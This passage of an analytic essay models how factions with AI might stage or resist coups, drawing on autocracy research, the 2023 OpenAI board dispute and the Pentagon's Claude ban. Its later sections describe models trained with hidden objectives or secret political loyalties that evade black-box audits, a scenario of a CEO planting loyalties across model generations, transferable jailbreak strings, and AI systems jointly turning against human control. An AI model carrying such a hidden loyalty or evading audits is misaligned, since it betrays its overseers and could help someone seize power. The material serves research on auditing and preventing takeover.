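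The model also assumes that the factions' strengths can be added together. This is roughly true of soldiers, legal powers and computing capacity, but three agencies with mediocre planning software don't get an excellent plan by pooling it. They may also waste effort on incompatible systems and arguments over who is in charge. If these problems reduced the three weaker factions' combined strength by a fifth, from 12 to 9.6, they could no longer beat a rival with 10.

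### Free riding and mistrust

Resisting a powerful leader is dangerous, and everyone who fears the leader benefits if somebody else does it. Each potential opponent therefore has a reason to free ride by leaving the risk to others. Having more opponents can make resistance less likely. Suppose any one of several agencies could stop a power grab, but doing so would harm that agency a quarter as much as success would benefit each of them. A lone agency would act. In the standard model of this dilemma, agencies that can't agree on who should go first each act with some probability. Nobody acts about 6 per cent of the time with two agencies and about 18 per cent of the time with five.

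Free riding is less of a problem in the example with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. If the faction with 3 stays out, the other two have only 9 against 10, and each of the three can see that the coalition needs its help. Factions are tempted to stay out when the others are strong enough without them. A country with a dozen capable AI agencies might be less well defended than it looks, unless it has decided in advance which of them must act.

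Evidence from autocracies since 1946 fits this idea. Generals make fewer attempts to replace the ruler but keep the regime when the ruling party is strong, and party officials make fewer when the military is strong. Party officials are also somewhat more likely to try when the army is heavily mechanised, perhaps because they know that tanks make generals reluctant to attempt a coup. But fear of betrayal could produce much the same pattern. A general may hold back because a strong party might remove the ruler itself, or because it might side with the ruler.

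Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that powerful elites with conflicting interests may be unable to agree on when or how to challenge a dictator, even if they all want the dictator weakened. An army, a legislature and an AI company might all fear a president's automated guard, but the army might want to take it over, the legislature to abolish it and the company to keep selling it software.

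A foreign threat can also keep a coalition from forming. *The Dictator’s Powersharing Dilemma* (2019) models elites who consider how they would fare if outsiders overthrew the regime. If they expect to fare badly, as Malaysian business elites did when facing communists from the 1940s to the 1970s, a strong outside threat can push them to stand by the ruler. If they expect to do reasonably well, they have less reason to stand by him. Egypt's army, for example, sided with protesters in 2011. Outsiders in the model come from within the country, but the logic probably extends to foreign rivals. Agencies that feared an internal fight would let another country take the lead in AI might put up with a domestic faction they would otherwise remove.

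### Promises that nobody can enforce

The strongest faction might try to prevent a coalition by offering its rivals a share of power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2022), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that paying rivals doesn't amount to sharing power with them unless the deal also leaves the ruler worse off for breaking it. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and similar oil states get lucrative public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to hold the ruler to the bargain.

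Strong institutions can impose that cost, for instance by giving rivals some control over policy. Where institutions are weak, rivals need their own weapons or soldiers, which brings back the guardianship dilemma. The commitment problem then applies to both sides, because the rivals must also promise not to use their power, and the ruler has little reason to believe them.

An agency that let rivals use its AI through accounts would be giving them a benefit it could withdraw by closing the accounts. If it gave them their own copies and the computers to run them, it would be sharing power and arming potential enemies. A cautious leader would therefore prefer to offer accounts, but cautious rivals would not accept them as a guarantee.

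The same difficulty exists inside a coalition of weaker factions. Acemoglu and colleagues solve it with a balance of strengths in which each potential victim can count on the others to refuse a further purge. AI might quickly upset this balance. If the faction with a strength of 5 improved to 8 a month after the three had won, it would be stronger than its two partners combined and could remove both. Partners who expected this might not join in the first place.

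### When leaders purge their rivals

A leader who fears a coalition may try to weaken its members before they act. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, argues that a dictator can use the office to gain power at the expense of allies, who may try to deter this by threatening a coup. In Svolik's account, secrecy helps the dictator gain power despite the threat, because allies who can't see what is happening don't know when to carry it out.

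Sudduth (2016) objects in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that many purges are public. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. Purges can also provoke the coup that a leader fears. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed General Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf's supporters took over the state within 17 hours.

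Sudduth explains why other leaders get away with it. Let *p*₁ be the elite's chance of success if it attempts a coup now, and *p*₂ its chance later if the leader leaves it alone. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The elite puts up with the purge as long as its later chance is still at least as good as its present one, which means

*c* ≤ *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

Suppose the elite would normally have a 50 per cent chance of beating the leader, but is disorganised today and has only a 20 per cent chance. The leader can then make a purge of size 1.5, which cuts the elite's later chance from 50 to 20 per cent, so the elite gains nothing by striking at once. If the elite's chance is already 50 per cent today, it won't tolerate any purge. Leaders should therefore purge when their rivals are temporarily weak, even though they need protection most when their rivals are strong.

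Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. A successful coup shows everyone that the new leader has powerful supporters, which makes another coup look hopeless for a while. As expected, leaders who had taken power in a coup faced a lower risk of being overthrown at first, and were more likely than other leaders to purge officers during their first several years. The data exclude officers who fought the new leader during the coup, so revenge doesn't explain the pattern.

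A stronger faction would be most dangerous to its rivals while they were changing over to new AI systems, or just after a security breach had forced them to switch off their old ones. Their chance of resisting would be low at that point but likely to recover, so waiting would look sensible to them, and the stronger faction could use the delay to make their weakness permanent.

### What a failed attempt costs

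A failed attempt to remove the strongest faction may leave it stronger. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied how dictators concentrated power in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They scored this concentration of power from 0 to 1, based on factors such as control of the security forces, appointments and the ruling party. The scores of dictators who survived a coup attempt rose by an average of 0.06 from one year to the next, compared with 0.009 for those who faced none.

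A failed coup gives a leader a strong motive to act and reveals who the enemies are. It also makes insiders who took no part afraid of losing their places to another faction, so they may accept measures they would once have resisted. Muammar Gaddafi governed Libya with a council of twelve officers and seemed to be losing power until some of its members organised a failed coup in 1975. He then cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977.

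Causation may partly run the other way, since a dictator who is already concentrating power gives rivals a reason to attempt a coup. Timoneda and colleagues also find that the effect is weaker over the long run and often hard to distinguish from zero after controlling for other factors. Still, an early surge in power could matter a lot if AI were improving quickly. The leader might use those first months to replace disloyal officers with loyal machines, and by the time the other factions recovered, it would be too late.

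### Striking before the gap opens

In Sudduth's model, an elite that expects to become weaker, as opposed to one that is temporarily weak, attempts a coup immediately, even if the leader does nothing to provoke it. Sudduth notes that the leader might be able to buy the elite off, but that earlier work shows bargaining fails when power shifts too far and too fast.

Suppose two factions are contesting state revenue worth 1 unit a year for ten years. The weaker one has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it strikes today, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the revenue. Striking is worth

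0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.

If the weaker faction waits a year and its chance falls to 45 per cent, its threat will be worth 0.45 × 0.8 × 9 = 3.24, and the stronger faction can keep the peace by giving it 0.76 of this year's revenue. But if its chance falls to 10 per cent, its threat will be worth only 0.72. Adding all of this year's revenue would raise that to only 1.72, so the weaker faction strikes. In this example, it strikes if waiting would reduce its chance below about 42 per cent, so a drop of more than 8 percentage points in one year starts a fight that both sides would rather avoid.

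If AI research accelerated as much as Cotra thinks it might, a drop of that size could happen within months. A faction slightly behind might therefore act because it expected to be far behind soon. In a country with working courts, the first strike could be lawful, such as a legislature cutting an agency's budget or a government taking over an AI company. Where there is no legal remedy, the army might attempt a coup to stop the interior ministry from becoming unbeatable.

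Secrecy would prevent this if the weaker faction had no idea that the balance was about to change. Svolik's emphasis on secrecy may suit AI better than it suits the purges in Sudduth's data, because an improvement in another agency's model is easier to miss than a general's dismissal. But a rival may have reason to strike on suspicion alone. Suppose the weaker faction in the example is unsure whether its chance will stay at 50 per cent or fall to 10. Even if the stronger faction hands over a full year's revenue, striking is the better choice once the weaker one puts the probability of a fall above about 21 per cent. A secret programme that is widely suspected could be more dangerous to its owner than an open one, because the owner can't reassure rivals by showing them that it is going badly.

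Inspecting a faction's programme calms its rivals only if it shows that the faction is not about to gain a decisive lead, or if it comes with a way to stop that lead. If inspectors confirmed that the faction would soon have such a lead, its rivals would learn that they had little time left to act.

### Beria's colleagues, 1953

When Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took charge of a ministry that combined the Soviet Union's ordinary and secret police. It had its own troops, guarded the Kremlin and held files on Beria's colleagues. Nobody else in the leadership had anything like it. Less than four months later, Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and other leaders had army officers arrest Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin. Army units entered Moscow in case the ministry's troops resisted. A special court condemned Beria to death in December.

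Beria was well ahead of each colleague in surveillance and armed police, but not ahead of a coalition that included the army. The conspirators were few and saw one another constantly, so they could talk without creating much for informers to report. Free riding was also less tempting when each of them might be the next victim and Malenkov, until then Beria's ally, was plainly needed. (Much of the inside story comes from Khrushchev, who had every reason to exaggerate his own part.)

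The coalition didn't last. Khrushchev forced Malenkov out as premier in 1955. Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and others tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957, and failed partly because Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who had helped arrest Beria, supported Khrushchev. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov a few months later. But these losers survived, and Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia. A faction can join a coalition more readily if it has less to lose should its partners later turn on it.

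Better surveillance might have saved Beria. AI that analysed the movements and conversations of every senior official could notice a small conspiracy that human informers missed. It would help less if the guards at the meeting were willing to let the arrest happen. A modern Beria would be much safer with loyal machine guards, provided they arrived before the minister's colleagues acted.

### OpenAI's board, 2023

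The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how misleading a formal majority can be, though it was not a coup, because nobody was trying to seize state power and the board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Former director Helen Toner testified that the board acted because of a pattern in Altman's behaviour, involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about such concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

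OpenAI's directors kept their plan to dismiss Altman secret and had enough votes to carry it out. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, a major investor that had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days with a reconstituted board, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Most of the directors who had dismissed him later left, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

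Under the coalition model, the board should have counted the people who could stop the company from working, rather than votes. The letter also solved the employees' coordination problem. A single researcher who resigned would have been easy to replace, but each signature made the next one safer, and everyone could see from the total that the board would lose. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the first to sign, although she had complained to the board about Altman. Toner later said that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was deciding the outcome.

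Sutskever signed too. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, which is different from wanting Altman back. When a fight would destroy what the factions are fighting over, even the people who started it may prefer to surrender. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable because it gave employees somewhere to go, and many of them also stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

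Staff still have some of this power. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes a more recent case in which employees prevailed over a senior executive. But their power depends on how many of them act together. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three said the company had put its corporate interests before safety.

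If AI had been doing the work of 700 of the 770 employees in 2023, the remaining 70 could still have resigned, and a few might have been hard to replace, but most of the company's work would have continued. Altman could not have taken the AI workers to Microsoft unless somebody handed over the models. The board would have had much less reason to give in, so automation would have strengthened the people with formal authority against a popular chief executive.

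That assumes the systems accepted the board's decision. If Altman had controlled their instructions and they had kept working for him, he might have continued to run the company after the directors dismissed him, and there would have been few employees left for either side to persuade. Microsoft's position would have been stronger in both cases, because AI systems need computers, and much of OpenAI's computing ran in Microsoft's data centres.

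## Would rival factions control AI of their own?

OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres, and armed forces that use AI usually depend on outsiders in several ways. In the opening example, the level 12 AI protects the rival security service only if the plotters can't take it away or secretly control it.

### What it takes to have AI

A faction that subscribes to an AI model depends on somebody else's computers. The supplier or the company that runs the data centre can cut off access in minutes. A contract promises access for a certain period, but the faction's own superiors can cancel it, and the supplier can break it even if a court later awards damages.

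A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A faction with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help. The developer can refuse to provide a newer version but can't delete the copy remotely. The faction also needs computing power, because a frontier model runs on racks of specialised chips. If the faction rents the chips, their owner can switch them off. If it owns them, an opponent has to cut the electricity, break in or send troops to shut them down.

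In every case, a faction's superiors could order it to stop using its AI. Even an army command that owns both the weights and the computers answers to a president or minister who can give that order. The command might ignore the order once it was resisting a coup, but it would probably obey months earlier, when the order looked like an ordinary procurement decision.

### How the US armed forces got their AI

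In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It was also giving the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run operations in particular regions or fields, access to general-purpose models through an Army workspace. Whoever ran that workspace could in principle have shut the others out.

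The Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a portal for all its military and civilian staff, in December 2025. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The portal already had Google's Gemini when officials added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). An admiral who used the portal to resist a general's coup would have the same models as the general, and the department's leaders could cut off either one's access.

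Classified work depended on a single developer. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic was the first to put frontier models on classified networks and that its model Claude supplied the Maven Smart System's language abilities. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from satellites, drones and other sources on one map. Officers can use it to pick a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. In exercises with Maven in 2023 and 2024, before Claude was added, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched a celebrated Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Software like this could leave far fewer people in a position to refuse an order.

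US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Two people told the Post that most parts of the military were using Claude with Maven every day by then, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). These accounts don't separate what Claude did from what Maven's other AI did, such as the systems that recognise objects in images.

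### Who could take Claude away

The government had banned Claude just before those strikes. The dispute was over two of Anthropic's terms of use, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

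On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation about an hour later.

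The government argued, in part, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. At a hearing in May, the Pentagon still claimed that the company might "pull the plug" over its ideological views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing this. Once the company hands the model to the department or a main contractor, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also could not enforce its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because they existed only in the contract.

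An Anthropic executive plotting a coup therefore could not have turned Claude off for soldiers who opposed the coup. The executive could have withheld the next model, which would matter more in a year-long struggle than in an overnight one. Developers can also train limits into a model, and those stay in the weights. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

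The president could take Claude away from most civilian agencies much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, said on the day of the order that it was suspending all Anthropic models. Within about a week the personnel office had blocked Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it and the Treasury had removed it. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to pull it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorise it, although Congress designed both to be fairly independent of the president. For an agency that might one day have to resist a president, an order like this one is probably a bigger risk than its supplier.

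The Defense Department took longer because it had built Claude into many systems. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models in classified systems. In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC, the department had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but stopped using them only around the start of October. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but his company sells Maven and has an interest in saying so.

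Two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. The district court in California ruled in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though nobody disputed that the department may choose its own suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. Two of the three judges hearing that case had questioned in May whether they could second-guess him at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive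 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to help an agency facing a coup. The California court ruled on the merits six months after the president's order, but several agencies had lost Claude within days of it.

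### What open-weight models give a faction that is cut off

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and no supplier can withdraw them. These open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The Pentagon has started to use open models as a second source. In May 2026 it signed agreements with companies including Reflection, which makes open-source AI, according to DW.

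A model some months old could still do much of what defenders need, such as comparing conflicting reports, checking their networks for intruders or planning troop movements. If the security service in the example lost its level 12 AI and fell back on an open model of level 9, the plotters would need less extra AI to overcome its resistance (*r*), but they would still need some. The older model would be least useful against plotters with new hacking tools that it couldn't recognise.

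The service would need to have installed the open model on computers it controlled before a coup began. Michael's complaint about classified networks suggests that installation takes months even when nobody is trying to stop it.

Open weights also help plotters, because a faction can retrain an open model to stop refusing illegal requests and no developer can cut off its access. Once open models are good enough for a takeover, every faction with enough computing power will have sufficient capability. The remaining differences between factions would be whether one has better AI than the rest and whose orders the soldiers and machines follow.

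### How a supplier could own its customers' AI

Michael defended the designation by writing that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That leaves the department with the same worry about every supplier, not just Anthropic, because nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden loyalty.

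A secret loyalty could begin with a company's leader. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces the company's staff with openly obedient AI, then tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models make their successors loyal too, and eventually one of the successors designs or runs military systems. After the first step, no one else needs to know. A government official or a foreign power could also plant a loyalty, but Forethought considers leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk.

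*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) tells a fictional story in which a chief executive uses unmonitored AI assistants to plant loyalties in successive models. The government forces competing developers to merge, the military comes to depend on the company's systems, and its models shape what the public reads. The story is not evidence that any of this is likely, but it illustrates why a loyalty planted in one company's models could matter even if rivals start out with their own AI, because a merger would leave them all using the same supplier's models.

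A faction is worse off with AI that is secretly loyal to a rival than with no AI. In the coalition example, factions with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 together had 12, enough to remove a faction with 10. If all the strength of the faction with 5 came from its AI, and the strongest faction could switch that AI off, the coalition would have 7 against 10. If the AI changed sides instead, the coalition would have 7 against 15. The other members would also have made their plans with a partner whose AI was reporting to the strongest faction.

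### What audits for hidden objectives have found

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated grader that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that asking the model about its objective did not work at all under realistic conditions.

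The model Marks and colleagues used was not loyal to anybody, but Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They retrained open-weight Qwen models of three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to do so. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants.

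The training set had about 60,000 artificial conversations. Some taught the model to refuse when the user's views or the politician differed, which made the loyalty very selective. In new conversations that met the conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the activating views, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

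Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only the models' written output. They tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and supplying the start of an answer for the model to continue, with 30 attempts for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. Auditors who did not know which politician the models were loyal to found nothing in 3,150 attempts across seven versions of the models, even when they knew what would activate the loyalty. When auditors knew the politician, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17 per cent.

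An auditor worried about a coup could guess the beneficiary more easily than that result suggests. Few people could use an army's AI to seize power, and the company's chief executive and the head of state would be obvious suspects. Asking 30 questions about each of 20 suspects would take only 600 questions. But this would probably miss a better-hidden loyalty. When the loyal examples were mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary training data, direct questions about the right politician exposed the loyalty in no more than 3 per cent of attempts, and never in the most diluted version.

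Automated auditing did little better. Petri, an AI auditor, held 20 conversations with each model at each level of information it was given, but could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals unless it was told which politician they were loyal to. When told both the politician and the activating condition, it brought out loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. It also got loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time from the smallest original model, which had not been trained to be loyal. Such false alarms would make it hard to prove a case against a powerful executive.

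Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for concerning content. It found loyal examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though its precision fell. This method depends on the company giving auditors the data it actually used. A plotter who controlled the records could give them a clean set instead, so auditors would need a way to verify that the finished model was trained on the data they received.

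None of these tests involved a model anywhere near the frontier. A more capable model might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. But a loyalty broad enough to help with a coup would have to affect many kinds of decision, which might give auditors more to find. Lamerton and Roger cite work showing that simple measurements of a model's internal activity can detect some hidden behaviours, but it is not yet known whether such measurements would catch a model trained to evade them.

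Repeated audits could catch what a single audit misses, because a loyalty that passes through several generations has to survive each one. If every generation faced an independent audit with a 20 per cent chance of finding it, the loyalty would survive five generations with a probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

With a 5 per cent chance of detection per audit, it would survive with a probability of about 0.77. These figures assume that the audits are independent. If auditors used AI from the compromised company, or repeated a test that the first model had passed, the later audits might add almost nothing.

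### When separate systems fail together

Rival factions' AI can also fail at the same time without anyone having planned it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and other unrelated organisations that used its software. If the army's AI and the presidential guard's AI ran on the same software, whoever first found a flaw in it could disable both forces' AI without having planted a loyalty in either beforehand.

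Buying models from different companies doesn't remove this risk. Maven has users at the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, several intelligence organisations and NATO allies, so two commands could choose different language models and still lose the same map. The models may also share weaknesses. Andy Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that strings of text designed to defeat the safety training of small open models often worked on the leading companies' models as well. Cotra argues that developers are likely to train the systems that run different militaries in broadly similar ways, so if those systems pursued goals of their own, several might turn against human control together, even if their goals differed.

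Suppose an army buys AI from three suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 per cent of crises. If all three also run on one platform that has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the army loses all its AI in about 2.1 per cent of crises. Adding a second platform would reduce that risk far more than adding a fourth supplier, which would barely change it.

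### What it would cost to spread access

The Pentagon has already adopted one of Forethought's recommendations, for reasons unrelated to coups. In May 2026 it announced agreements to use AI from eight companies on classified networks, and Michael told CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as DefenseScoop reported. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and combatant commanders had also begun to call small AI companies themselves. If those calls lead to separate contracts, individual commands may get AI that others in the department lack, which would carry the risks of any new independent force.

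Having several suppliers protects the department against a company that wants to stop selling to it, but does much less to protect an agency against the department. The companies agreed to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their technology, according to the Miami Herald. The same department leaders can close the portal or cancel the contracts, however many companies are involved.

Using more suppliers also makes it more likely that some of an army's AI has a secret loyalty. If each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, an army with one supplier has a 10 per cent chance that all its AI serves someone else. With four independent suppliers, the chance that all are compromised falls to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to 34 per cent. Whether four suppliers are safer than one depends on how the other three suppliers' systems would respond if one were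 compromised. A disloyal quarter of the force would probably lose if the rest resisted a coup, but it might be enough if the rest did nothing, as Davidson warned about an even smaller share.

Relying on several AI companies also has considerable practical drawbacks. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months, integration with classified systems is slow, and each additional company gives spies another place to steal secrets or weights. Cotra argues that trying to keep several developers at the same level would tighten the race, leaving each less time to make its AI safe, and that a government would struggle to do it.

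Giving a legislature the same AI as the president helps only if the president can't take it away. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to provide Claude to all three branches of government. But that agency is part of the executive branch, and it was among the first to suspend Claude when the president ordered it. For dependable access, a legislature would need its own contract, its own budget and preferably its own computers.

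The experiments suggest that auditors need more than a user account and should have the model's weights and training data, which are extremely sensitive. A thief who took the weights from an auditor could run the model without restrictions, and a partisan legislator with a powerful model could use it to dig up private information about opponents. Letting auditors examine the model in a secure room, without taking a copy, would reduce the risk of theft. But the company would control the room and might control the computers in it.

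Cotra would go further and require AI companies to let anyone buy any model that they use internally. This would directly prevent a company from keeping its best AI to itself, so an army or legislature would not have to depend on the company's willingness to share. But criminals and foreign spies could also buy the strongest hacking tools unless the company had made them safe first. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it began with an initiative for defensive cybersecurity work and later gave access to government partners. A strict version of Cotra's rule would seem to rule out that kind of gradual release, or would force the company to stop using the model internally until it could sell it to everyone.

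The rule might also intensify the race between developers. Competitors could buy each new model at once, study it and use it to speed up their own research, which would shrink the leader's advantage. The leader might respond by spending less time on safety before the next release. A company could also technically obey the rule but set a price that only its allies could pay, or sell so little computing power with the model that buyers got far less out of it than its own executives did.

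If the model had a secret loyalty, selling it to everyone would be the quickest way to get it into every rival's systems. Auditors should therefore examine a model before the rule requires its sale, which would leave the company as its only user for at least a few weeks. Cotra pairs the sales rule with a second rule that companies must train their models to obey the law over the company and must stop executives from secretly changing this. She adds that a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules.

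A narrower rule would require sale only to vetted buyers, such as the legislature, the courts, several armed services and independent auditors. It would put fewer dangerous tools in criminals' hands and would still prevent one faction from having the newest models to itself. But if the president appoints the person who vets buyers, that person could exclude the institutions that a self-coup would have to overcome.

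## How large and how long a lead would a faction need?

If a rival does resist, with AI that the plotters can't switch off, the value of the plotters' lead depends on how much an advantage in strength affects the outcome. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of rival sides into their chances of winning. Gordon Tullock devised the best-known one for contests in which people spend effort to win a prize such as a monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, lawsuits and election campaigns have the same structure, and proposed a second formula.

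### From strengths to chances

If the two sides have strengths *a* and *b*, Tullock's formula gives the first side a chance of

*a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ).

Equal strengths always give each side 50 per cent. The exponent *m* determines how much an advantage is worth:

| *m* | Chance of winning with twice the rival's strength | Lead needed for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 per cent | 81 times as strong |
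| 1 | 67 per cent | 9 times as strong |
| 3 | 89 per cent | 2.1 times as strong |

As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, which is what the classic Lanchester equations of combat assume.

In this formula only the ratio of the strengths matters, so 20 against 10 is the same contest as 2,000 against 1,000. In Hirshleifer's alternative, only the gap matters. The first side's chance is

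1 / (1 + exp[−*k*(*a* − *b*)]),

where exp is the exponential function and *k* plays the part of *m*. With *k* at 0.04, a faction with 40 against 20 has a 69 per cent chance. If both sides double their strength, to 80 against 40, the chance rises to 83 per cent. So if everyone's AI improved by the same factor, the leading faction would become more dangerous under this formula but not under Tullock's.

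Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits a clash on an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed. He thinks the difference formula suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and a winner who may be tired or distracted, which sounds more like a coup. The difference formula also allows for surrender. Under Tullock's ratio formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything, so both sides always commit some effort. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference formula, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of effort. The second does best by committing none, and still has a 7 per cent chance of winning. A security service that expected to do tolerably well under the new rulers might also choose not to fight.

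The ratio formula is easier to work with, though, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show four ways to derive it. The examples below use it, but theory can't supply the value of *m* for AI.

### The minimum level, and the rivals who count

Neither formula includes a minimum strength. If nobody resists, *b* is zero, and Tullock's formula gives the plotters a 100 per cent chance with any AI. But a faction that needs level 10 AI will fail with level 3, even if no one else has any AI. If we treat AI levels as strengths, the plotters' chance is zero below level 10 and follows the contest formula from level 10 upwards.

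The rival's strength also needs adjusting. It should include only AI whose commanders would resist and that the plotters can't disable. Suppose the plotters have a strength of 12, while the other services have 24 between them and can combine it without loss. Commanders with half of that strength would resist, and half of their AI runs on systems that the plotters don't control. The effective opposition is

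24 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.

With *m* at 3, the plotters would have an 11 per cent chance against the full 24 but an 89 per cent chance against 6. A faction with a strength of 9 would also be well ahead of 6, and the formula alone would give it a 77 per cent chance, but it would still fail because its strength is below the minimum of 10.

Multiplying the two shares assumes that a commander's willingness to resist is unrelated to whether his AI system is independent. If the commanders who would resist are the ones who insisted on owning their computers, the effective opposition is 12 and the plotters' chance is only 50 per cent. If all the independent systems belong to commanders who would stay in their barracks, the plotters face no AI opposition.

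In this calculation, persuading half the willing commanders to stand aside helps the plotters exactly as much as doubling their AI's strength. Plotters who are good at persuading commanders may therefore not need a stronger AI. Defenders can also strengthen their own position without improving their AI, by moving it onto computers they control.

The contest formula also makes *r*, the extra AI that opposition makes necessary, depend on how much risk the plotters will accept. If they want an 80 per cent chance of success and *m* is 3, they need about 1.6 times the effective opposition. Against an opposition of 6, they need about 9.5, which is below the minimum, so *r* is zero. Against 12, they need about 19, so *r* is 9.

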